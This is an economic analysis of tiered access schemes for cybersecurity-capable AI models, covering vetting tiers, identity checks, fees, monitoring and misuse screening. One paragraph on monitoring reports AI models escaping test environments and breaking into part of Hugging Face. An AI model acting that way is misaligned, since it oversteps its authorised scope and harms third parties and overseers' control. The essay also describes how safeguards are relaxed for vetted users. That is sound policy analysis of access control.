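Zhang and Zhang also scored OpenAI's models over time, and the index fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.60 for GPT-3 and 0.37 for GPT-4. They attribute the fall to commercial incentives, since exclusion becomes more profitable as a firm's technology and market position improve. Those incentives probably explain part of the fall, but OpenAI also gave the risk of misuse as a reason for gating GPT-3, and the scores are not enough to separate the two motives.

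Some of the index's scores are hard to defend. Qwen gets only 0.30 for non-rivalry, although anyone can copy its weights without taking anything from anyone else. The score is low largely because the index counts Qwen's 40 million downloads as user load, even though the people who download the model don't all use the same servers. ChatGPT gets the same load score, with 1.6 billion monthly visits to a service that can get crowded. The index doesn't separate the weights from the computing time. The capacity scores are also weak, because the index assumes the maximum for four of the five models.

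The ranking also depends on the equal weights. Zhang and Zhang tried random weights between 20 and 50 per cent for each score, and report that the open-weight models kept the top two places more than 95 per cent of the time. But if non-rivalry counts for half and the other two scores for a quarter each, Claude (about 0.65) and Gemini (0.61) both overtake Qwen (0.55). The paper's text and table also disagree in places. For example, Zhang and Zhang attribute Llama's first place mainly to an exceptionally high score for externalities, but Qwen's score is higher in the table.

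A more basic problem is that the index counts all exclusion as a loss, while the risk of misuse is only one of several ingredients in a third of the score. Zhang and Zhang rate both Llama and Qwen as high-risk for misuse, yet the two still come top. That may be fair in a measure of how public a model is, but it means that a high score is no argument for releasing a dangerous model. Their simulation of the AI market points the same way. Subsidies for open-source models raised social welfare by about 2.5 per cent over the baseline, while a tax on harmful side effects raised it by about 11 per cent. The simulation is highly simplified, so the order of the two policies is more informative than the size of the gap.

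### Who owns the pool

In Buchanan's theory, the members own the facility and split its cost, but a frontier model belongs to a company, and its users are customers. *AI and the Economy* accounts for this difference by saying that AI resembles a club good on the demand side but is supplied by a small number of competing firms.

In the swimming pool example, ownership can change both the number of members and who gains. If the members own the pool, which costs 5,000 dollars a year, they stop at 100 people, each 200 dollars better off. If one company owns the only pool in town, it can charge each swimmer up to what membership is worth, which is 300 dollars less 50 cents for every member. Its profit is highest with 300 members paying 150 dollars each, which brings in 45,000 dollars and leaves 40,000 after costs. The swimmers are then no better off than if they had not joined. If other companies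 can open identical pools, competition brings the membership of each back to 100 and returns the gain to the swimmers.

The owner therefore admits three times as many people as the members would have chosen. Members weigh each newcomer against the crowding they will suffer themselves, whereas an owner minds crowding only to the extent that it lowers the price customers will pay. Crowding hardly lowers the price of a non-rival capability, so a commercial developer starts with a reason to admit anyone who can pay. If it turns away paying customers because they might do harm, its reason must come from elsewhere, such as the law, its reputation or the convictions of the people who run it.

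A club owned by its members would not necessarily do better. Members of a swimming club have no particular reason to care what other members do away from the pool. But if the members were banks and hospitals sharing a model that finds software flaws, they would be among the likely victims of any attacker they let in, so they would want to check applicants carefully. They would have less reason to worry about harm to anyone outside the club.

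Ownership also lets the developer set terms that customers cannot easily inspect. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition law, points out that outsiders have trouble seeing who gets priority, where a request sits in the queue or how a provider decides who is eligible. Providers can plausibly attribute differences in treatment to capacity, safety or abuse prevention. Some of them also compete with their own customers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a firm lost access to a model because it looked dangerous or because it was building a rival product.

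## Who gets into today's access tiers, and on what terms?

Crowding gives a commercial developer little reason to turn away paying customers, but by December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both refusing them some cybersecurity work. Anyone can use the companies' general models to review code or patch a known flaw, but safeguards soon start to block requests that go further. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals who want fewer refusals have to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak.

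### From an ID check to a set of tiers

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using its most advanced models through the API. Verification required a government-issued ID. Each ID could be used for only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), and some organisations would not qualify. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that the company had not published its grounds for refusal and raised concerns about what would happen to people's biometric data if a verification firm went bankrupt. Under the stricter rule now set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may have their access blocked.

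Checking a customer's ID doesn't reveal what they intend to do. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot scheme that tried to take purpose into account as well as identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The request looks the same whether the user plans to repair the code or attack it. Refusing all such requests frustrates defenders, so OpenAI gave verified users more leeway. Security teams could also express interest in an invite-only level with even more permissive models.

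Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself when it launched the project on 7 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). A week later, OpenAI announced that it would extend Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to base access on objective methods such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to automate more of the process over time. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

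The two companies differed less in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber went at first only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists mostly big banks and technology firms as participants, such as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Nvidia, a group similar to Glasswing's.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing from roughly 50 organisations to about 200. The new organisations had to meet its security requirements before getting access. They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The company also expected the most advanced cyber tools to be needed by hundreds of thousands of organisations,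 researchers and software maintainers, far too many to pick by hand.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up with tiers and application forms. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. Anthropic already had a simpler application scheme for its Opus and Sonnet models, and on 6 October it relaunched the scheme as a three-tier programme that also covered Mythos.

### Anthropic's three tiers

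All three tiers offer the same models but differ in how much the safeguards allow. The programme covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic's safeguards on biology research stay on in every tier.

Defense Access is for people who protect systems. Members can use the models to analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins and check whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows applications from organisations and from individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Applicants need a paid plan. They show a government photo ID, sometimes take a live selfie, describe their security work and accept the terms. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

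Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Members can have the models write exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations may apply, and the evidence they need depends on what they are:

- An established security firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw.
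- A smaller firm without such a proof must have been in business for at least a year. It needs public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.
- A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or an internal test report.

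Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to make these decisions within two weeks, though high demand has slowed them.

Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems, such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. A team has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not qualify an organisation by itself. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target for how long this takes. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models.

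No tier permits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working.

An applicant with the right documents may still not get in. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several possible reasons: the organisation's main business has little to do with defence, Anthropic cannot confirm who it is, or it operates somewhere that the authorities could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

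Members must let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models. Approval covers only work on a member's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and can lose its membership if it proceeds without it.

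### OpenAI's Daybreak

Both the models and the safeguards vary by Daybreak tier. A customer without approval gets the general models with standard safeguards and no access to the specialised cyber models. With Daybreak Blue, some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, refuse fewer security requests, but OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards. Daybreak Red also relaxes Astra's safeguards and adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Red customers need further approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

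Red makes far more difference than Blue to the riskiest requests. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue turns off the filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse much less.

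With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires them to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret code nobody can copy. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI first planned to require the keys from 1 September, but later gave existing users until 1 October.

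Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains why OpenAI wants both an identity check and a passkey. The identity check connects an account to a real person at application, and the passkey protects the account at every later login. Without the passkey, a criminal could trick an approved researcher into typing a password on a fake website and then use the researcher's access.

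Both companies use an outside firm, Persona, for identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that Persona holds the ID photos and selfies, and that Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train its models on this data.

Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI may ask about their security expertise, their planned work and the accounts they will use. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. Members may not resell access, pass it on to third parties or build it into products for customers. OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

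OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company first opened it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Users face stricter identity and account requirements and more monitoring. Organisations using the API must also register the internet addresses they will connect from.

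OpenAI at one point found a technical fault in its identity verification. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and invited their owners to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would get back in.

The table summarises the terms as of early December 2026.

| Level of access | Who may apply | What they must show | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, security work, basic account security | None by default |
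| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus evidence of testing work, background checks and company-controlled devices | 75 per organisation |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | The same security controls and more, authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | 25 per organisation |
| OpenAI: standard | Open to customers generally | No Daybreak approval | Does not apply |
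| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware key | Approved users only |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, expertise and intended use | Approved users only |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Separate approval and extra security | A small number of customers at first |

### Reading the terms as club rules

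Buchanan's club needs few rules because its members are identical and keeping other people out costs nothing. A real swimming club must check cards at the door, stop members from lending them and expel people who misbehave. The AI schemes have a counterpart to each rule, but many of these counterparts serve a different purpose. Neither company describes its scheme as a club, so the comparison is an inference from the theory.

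In a swimming club, the fee divides the cost of the pool among members and keeps out people who do not value it enough. The AI schemes rely much less on fees. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the earlier version of its programme as free to join, and members of the current one pay for their plan or usage. Some members get a subsidy. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services.

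A subsidy would be odd in Buchanan's model, where nothing a member does affects outsiders, but it makes more sense if members benefit outsiders. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs it is safer, and few of them will ever pay the volunteer or the AI developer. The subsidies may also be good business, since the organisations they bring in might later become paying customers.

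The membership tests have a similar logic. Economists who studied clubs with differing members mostly distinguished those members by income or by how much they wanted the good. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how many other people would suffer if someone attacked their software, and OpenAI considers how useful an applicant is to the wider security community. The other checks are for signs that an applicant might harm outsiders or let someone else do so.

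Per-token charges and usage limits are closest to Buchanan's original theory. For example, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* allows 500 requests a minute at the lowest paid level, and the limit rises automatically as a customer spends more. OpenAI says such limits ensure "fair and reliable access", which addresses the problem of crowding in Buchanan's theory. They do little to restrain a careful attacker, who may need only a few requests and can pay for a higher limit.

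Helsley and Strange expected a provider to monitor its customers if it wanted to charge for each use. AI developers mostly monitor for harm instead, and Anthropic gives up some sales to do so. By default, its programme requires that a person can review whatever its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Anthropic's models, does not yet support such reviews, so for now only organisations with a data retention exemption can use the programme there.

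Monitoring also creates risks for members, because a security team's records can reveal where its employer's systems are weak. In late October, OpenAI told Blue users that it would start using data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that some users were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Matin replied that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The dispute shows a problem with running a club this way, since the records that help a developer catch an attacker could also help it build a better product.

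Monitoring also has to cover members with good intentions. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online store of AI models and code. This did not require a malicious customer, so background checks on users cannot prevent this kind of external harm. According to Johnson, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the incident so that it would stick to the systems a user had told it to test.

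The ban on resale resembles a rule against lending out a membership card. A swimming club has such a rule mainly to protect its income. An AI developer has that reason too, but a member who resells access also replaces the developer's checks with their own, and those might consist only of taking a credit card number. Anthropic's rules for serving customers depend on how much of the model reaches the customer, so a member can share some of the benefit of access without sharing the capability. A security firm can apply to run the model itself and give clients a finished report. With Defense Access, it can also apply to offer a product whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

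Developers can expel members from their access tiers, a power that has no use in a club model where members are identical and well behaved. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can remove an individual who turns off the required account security, and that person must pass another identity check and another review to get back in. Members removed for reasons like these can usually keep using the general models with ordinary safeguards, so expulsion is less drastic than closing an account, and a developer can justify it on weaker evidence.

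### Why the limit is 75 people

Anthropic does not explain its limits of 75 and 25 users, but they make little sense as a way to prevent crowding. They cap the number of people, although one tester running a hundred AI agents can put more load on the servers than 75 people asking occasional questions. They also apply to each organisation separately, so a hundred organisations with Red Team Access could have 7,500 users. An administrator counts towards the limit even if they never send the model a request. The limit is lowest for the most dangerous work, although every tier uses the same models.

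It is easier to understand the limits as a way to reduce risk. Each additional person might misuse the model, make a careless mistake or lose control of their account. Suppose that each user has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one incident among n users is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

That comes to about 2.5 per cent for 25 users, 7 per cent for 75 and 63 per cent for 1,000. The one in 1,000 is invented, but the risk rises with the number of users for any fixed chance per person. An administrator who can grant access to others is a risk even without using the model, which may be why Anthropic counts administrators. If an organisation goes over its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

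The limit reduces the risk from any one organisation, but the total risk depends heavily on how many organisations Anthropic admits, and its published rules set no maximum. With the same invented numbers, 7,500 users would cause seven or eight serious incidents a year on average.

It is harder to tell why OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with a small group. The company had a plausible safety reason, but a chip shortage would also lead it to start small.

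Crowding also implies a best number of members, whereas external harm gives a developer only a standard for judging each applicant. In the $5,000 swimming pool, the 101st member is a problem because 100 people are already in the water, but the 76th tester is no more dangerous than the 75th. Suppose a tester's work is worth $50,000 a year to society, and there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious incident that costs outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000, so admitting the tester is worthwhile however many others there are. If an incident costs $100 million, the expected harm is $100,000, and the developer should turn the tester away even if the club is empty.

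A limit on numbers can still be sensible if some people need access more than others. The first few people on a team that tests power grids may be unable to do their work without access, while the fiftieth might use it twice a year. Each added person then brings less benefit but about the same risk. Consistent with this, Anthropic advises members to keep Specialized Access for the small group whose work the safeguards still block under Red Team Access, and to give no special access to employees who do no security work.

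## Can fees and identity checks tell misusers from legitimate users?

Buchanan's membership condition weighs two effects that a newcomer has on existing members, crowding them and sharing their costs. A developer that also cares about people outside the club has to add the harm a newcomer might do to them. It should then admit a person if:

b > c + pH

Here b is the benefit of the person's access, c is the congestion they cause, p is the chance that they misuse the model and H is the harm if they do. The benefit includes gains to other people, such as those who use software that a volunteer repairs. The fee is left out because it only moves money from the user to the developer. H counts only harm that refusing access would prevent, so it is zero for a criminal who could do the same damage with another tool.

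This rule goes beyond Buchanan's theory of clubs by adding the usual economic treatment of side effects, in which a decision should take account of the costs that fall on others.

For most people the expected harm, pH, is tiny. Suppose access is worth $500 a year to a student who causes $20 of congestion and has a one in a million chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10, so the developer should admit the student. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected harm would be $10,000 and the developer should refuse. Yet the two applications could look the same. A developer can get some idea of H by testing the model, but p depends on the person.

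### Why a higher fee can let in the wrong people

A uniform fee sorts people by how much they are willing to pay. Suppose a student would pay up to $500 for a year's access, a security tester at a small firm up to $5,000, and a ransomware gang up to $200,000. A fee of $1,000 would exclude the student but not the gang, and any fee high enough to exclude the gang would also exclude the tester.

A fee can even raise the share of members who are malicious. Suppose a million people want access and 100 of them are malicious. If a $1,000 fee puts off 90 per cent of the legitimate users but only 10 per cent of the malicious ones, 99,990 legitimate users and 90 malicious ones remain. The fee has kept out ten malicious users and almost 900,000 legitimate ones, and the malicious share has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000.

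A personal fee of c + pH would work much better, for the same reason Berglas's charge works for crowding. If H is $10 million, the student would pay $30, while a gang that is certain to attack would pay at least $10 million, far more than the attack is worth to it. But the developer doesn't know p, and the people who know it best have a reason to lie. The gang would apply as a student, much as Ben could understate what the garden was worth to him.

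Charging everyone the average expected harm does not solve the problem. With 100 misusers in a million users, the average is $1,000, the same fee that drove away most of the legitimate users. The average among the users who stay is about $9,000. Raising the fee to match would drive away more legitimate users and push the average up again. Insurance markets can unravel in much the same way when a premium based on average risk drives away the safest customers.

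The developer or the courts could instead make misusers pay after the misuse. Nobody would then need to estimate p in advance, but someone would have to find the misuser, and the misuser would need to have $10 million to pay.

### Screening a million applicants

An identity check is in effect an estimate of p based on facts about a person, such as their employer, country and past work. Some checks also compare what applicants say with public records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that sellers of AI chips compare a buyer's declared use with business registries and annual reports. It treats this as one layer of enforcement, not as the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

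Any such check lets in some misusers and turns away some legitimate users. In a hypothetical example, the same million people apply for free access, and a check stops 95 per cent of the malicious applicants but also refuses 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 |
| Refused | 95 | 19,998 |
| Admitted | 5 | 979,902 |

The check is fairly accurate, but it refuses about 210 legitimate users for each misuser it stops. Legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful refusals.

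The check keeps out 95 misusers, each of whom would do harm H, but wrongly refuses 19,998 legitimate users. If running the check costs nothing, it breaks even when H is about 210 times the loss to each wrongly refused user. The next table shows the net gain or loss from the check, in millions of dollars, under the same assumptions.

| Harm per misuser | Refused user loses $100 | Refused user loses $5,000 | Refused user loses $50,000 |
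|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −1 | −99 | −999 |
| $1 million | +93 | −5 | −905 |
| $100 million | +9,498 | +9,400 | +8,500 |

If misuse means a nasty email campaign that does $10,000 of damage, the check does more harm than good even if a refusal costs a legitimate user only $100. If it means an attack that does $100 million of damage, the check is worthwhile even if a refusal costs that user $50,000.

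A worthwhile check may still leave too much risk. If each misuser would do $1 billion of harm, the five who get through would do $5 billion, or about $5,100 for each person admitted. Unless access is worth more than that to the average user, the developer should not offer the model on these terms.

The check refuses fewer legitimate users for each misuser it stops if the developer applies it only to people who ask for the dangerous capability. Suppose 10,000 people want a model to write exploits and 50 of them are malicious. With the same error rates, the check stops 47 or 48 misusers and refuses 199 legitimate users, about four for each misuser. Refused applicants can also keep using the general model, so each mistaken refusal does less harm. This is a good reason to put the strictest checks on a narrow tier and keep access to the general model fairly open.

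### How well checks work in banking and DNA synthesis

Banks have used KYC checks for decades, mainly to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested these checks by setting up shell companies, which exist mostly on paper and can hide their owners. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. In thousands of emails, the researchers asked every internationally connected bank in the world for an account.

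Under the rules, banks should examine riskier customers more closely, but the banks barely distinguished between the companies, if at all. They also responded little to how much money a company offered, so greed does not explain the result well. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks may simply follow routines.

A routine check that doesn't respond to risk is almost useless for estimating p. If the check in the example refused 2 per cent of everyone, it would stop two misusers and turn away 9,999 legitimate users for each misuser stopped.

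Strict banks can also hurt customers. *Debanked* (2024), a paper from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, reports that UK banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, when new rules on money laundering became law. In about half the cases, the bank could not satisfy itself that the customer was not involved in money laundering or terrorist financing. This does not establish how many of these customers were innocent, but a customer can fail to satisfy a bank without being guilty.

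DNA synthesis is a closer match to AI. Companies make DNA to order, and a small share of the possible sequences could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, so some companies check both the sequence and the customer. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes an FBI-approved test of 38 suppliers. The customer used a pseudonym and a false affiliation to order DNA from a dangerous virus, and 36 of the suppliers shipped it. No law required them to check, so the test shows how little some firms do voluntarily, but it doesn't show how well a careful check can work.

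Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) measured careful checks more directly in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They gave two experts and several AI models 41 customer profiles based on real researchers. The checks covered whether the customer worked where they claimed to, whether the institution was a genuine life sciences organisation, whether the email address belonged to it, and whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list. The best AI set-up was right 90.2 per cent of the time and the experts 89.0 per cent, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. The AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review, compared with $14.04 for the fully human one.

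These percentages measure how accurately the screeners verified facts, not how well they spotted malicious people. When Acelas and colleagues tried a fabricated profile, the AI set-ups caught most of the warning signs, but eight out of ten accepted a fake institution that resembled a real company. Most of them used accurate information about the real company to clear the fake one. A determined attacker will choose this kind of disguise, so accuracy on honest applicants may be a poor guide to the 95 per cent in the example.

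Proof of identity also does not show what the customer plans to do. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, separate three things a supplier may want to verify: who the customer is, whether they are a legitimate researcher, and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence they ordered. Recent guidance calls for checking every customer's identity but making the other two checks only when an order contains a worrying sequence, much like the narrow tier in the example.

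The last check, on intended use, is the hardest. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers asked to describe their plans often write just "research purposes". Even a detailed description can be hard to judge, since an expert in one pathogen may know little about another. An AI developer that asks applicants about their intended use will probably have the same problem.

Legitimate users who don't fit the expected pattern can look suspicious. Suppliers often check that a customer's email address belongs to their institution, but researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses. Acelas and colleagues warn that people with little public documentation, such as early-career researchers and staff at new companies, may face longer reviews or closer scrutiny. An overall error rate of 2 per cent could therefore mean a rate close to zero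 for professors in London and a far higher one for new programmers in Lagos.

Reviewing refusals by hand can restore access for some of these people. In the example, the check refuses 20,093 applicants in all, and reviewing them at $14.04 each would cost about $280,000, a small sum if a wrongful refusal costs the user $5,000. The true cost would be higher, because the $14.04 does not cover writing to applicants and waiting for documents. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that people who commented on the US guidelines for DNA screening often named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost.

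This evidence suggests that a supplier can have a check in place that does very little, though it doesn't give the error rates of an AI developer's checks. In both industries, as with AI, most of the harm falls on outsiders, so a supplier that checks carefully bears the cost while other people get most of the benefit. An AI developer may have more to lose, because its name would be attached to a well-publicised attack. It can also keep monitoring a customer after approval, whereas DNA suppliers lose control of a sequence when they ship it, so their initial decision matters more.

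### What a known identity adds

An identity check that blocks nobody can still be useful if it makes people easier to find afterwards. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, argues that know-your-customer (KYC) checks deter some people from trying and help the authorities investigate others, but often look ineffective because people count only the customers they block.

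Its analogy is LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that the police can find the car if it is stolen. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one.

Suppose an attack would earn a gang $200,000 and getting caught would cost it the equivalent of $2 million. If the police have a 1 per cent chance of tracing the attack to the gang, the expected penalty is $20,000 and the attack is worth the risk. If verified identities raise that chance to 20 per cent, the expected penalty is $400,000 and the gang is better off not attacking. This deterrent works only on people who fear the penalty, and a state-backed hacker whose government will never hand them over has much less to fear from being identified.

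LoJack also depended on thieves not knowing which cars had it. In IFP's model of DNA orders, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, because a determined customer can go to one that doesn't. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 per cent. IFP's target is 80 per cent, which assumes that customers can't easily tell who screens. The exact target also depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, and the article comes from employees of a funder of screening tools.

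The few companies that host the strongest AI models could reach that level of coverage fairly easily. It would be harder to keep attackers unsure which models are covered, since everyone knows which ones have open weights.

Identity checks also make it harder for expelled users to return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where anyone can easily get a new name. People can then misbehave, drop the name once it has a bad reputation, and start again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they build a good reputation, but honest newcomers suffer as well. An AI developer that lets people open accounts freely faces the same problem. It can restrict all new accounts for a while, or require an identity that people cannot easily replace and treat newcomers better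 from the start.

Lasting expulsion also protects the accuracy of the check. If an attacker can apply under a new name each time, and each application has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting in within 14 attempts. Linking the attempts to one person would stop the attacker after the first refusal, but only if the attacker cannot borrow or buy someone else's identity.

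A developer can also use verified identities to connect actions that look harmless separately. Someone might use one account to find a flaw, a second to write an exploit and a third to hide the exploit from security software. If all three accounts are tied to the same verified person, the developer might notice the pattern. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes tying logs of large-scale cloud computing to each customer's identity so that the authorities can trace and revoke access.

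The same attacker could spread the work across several companies. IFP suggests a shared credential that researchers could use with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. Researchers would prove their legitimacy once, which would save money, and the system could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would see.

### What use reveals about intent

An applicant can prepare documents to satisfy the person checking them, but a request to a model has to describe at least part of the work. A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible company still has to ask, at some point, for something useful to a crime. Orders for DNA are similarly revealing. IFP points out that sellers of almost any product could check their customers, but a DNA order can also show directly whether someone wants part of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein.

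Checking content can also be cheaper than checking customers. For orders of gene-length DNA, Acelas and colleagues cite costs of £0.10 per order to screen the sequence and £0.95 to check the customer.

Monitoring also lets a developer accumulate evidence about a user, whereas a document check at sign-up happens only once. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is malicious, and the developer sees a user make a pattern of requests that is 100 times as common among malicious users as among others. The chance that this user is malicious rises to about 1 in 100, which is enough to justify a question but hardly a ban. If the developer then sees a second, unrelated sign of the same strength, the chance rises to about one in two.

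But the signs of misuse often appear together in legitimate work too. A professional tester may probe a login page, write an exploit and try to avoid detection in one afternoon, just as an attacker would. If the tester provides a contract that names the system, the developer can compare it with the requests. Monitoring and document checks therefore work better together than alone.

Monitoring works badly against someone who needs very little help from the model. An attacker who asks for one exploit, describes it as a test and never returns leaves hardly any pattern to find. The developer may recognise the misuse only after the model has delivered the answer. An attacker can also ask for innocent-looking parts and assemble them elsewhere. The developer may also see little of what customers with data retention exemptions do.

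### Proposals for setting the terms

In 2025, AI policy researchers proposed a strategy for cybersecurity called differential access, which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. They wanted developers to ask who could use a capability well, as well as who might abuse it. A developer first rates the model's cyber skills from level 0, no skill, to level 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the 5 counts. The developer then chooses among three approaches:

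- **Promote access** for lower-risk capabilities, by releasing them openly or helping defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage access** for riskier ones, with identity checks and different tiers for different users.
- **Deny by default** for the most dangerous, with access for a few defenders under close supervision.

The proposal ranks defenders by criticality (how much others depend on them) and maturity (how securely and competently they can use the model). It gives priority to organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, and to critical organisations that need help, such as many power companies. Independent security researchers come next, because they are often skilled and their work can protect many others. The minimum standards it suggests include moderately good security, a way to oversee use of the model, a record of resolving security incidents,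 and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations.

These criteria fit the admission rule quite well. A more capable model raises H, a more critical defender raises b, and a more mature defender is less likely to have its account stolen. The criteria are weaker at judging intent. A clean record and a good reputation are some evidence of good intent, but a malicious employee at a mature company would pass most of the tests. Power companies are a harder case, since one may have a lot to gain from access but secure its accounts poorly.

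For the most dangerous models, the proposal offers a way to avoid part of that choice. The operator could run the model itself, simulate an attack on a power company and report the weaknesses it found, much as security firms can apply to do for clients under Anthropic's programme. But the power company might have to give the operator access to some of its most sensitive systems.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes set the tiers, not the developers. Their scheme covers AI in general and has three tiers:

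| Tier | Purpose | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Broad, with anonymous use and open weights |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no public weights |

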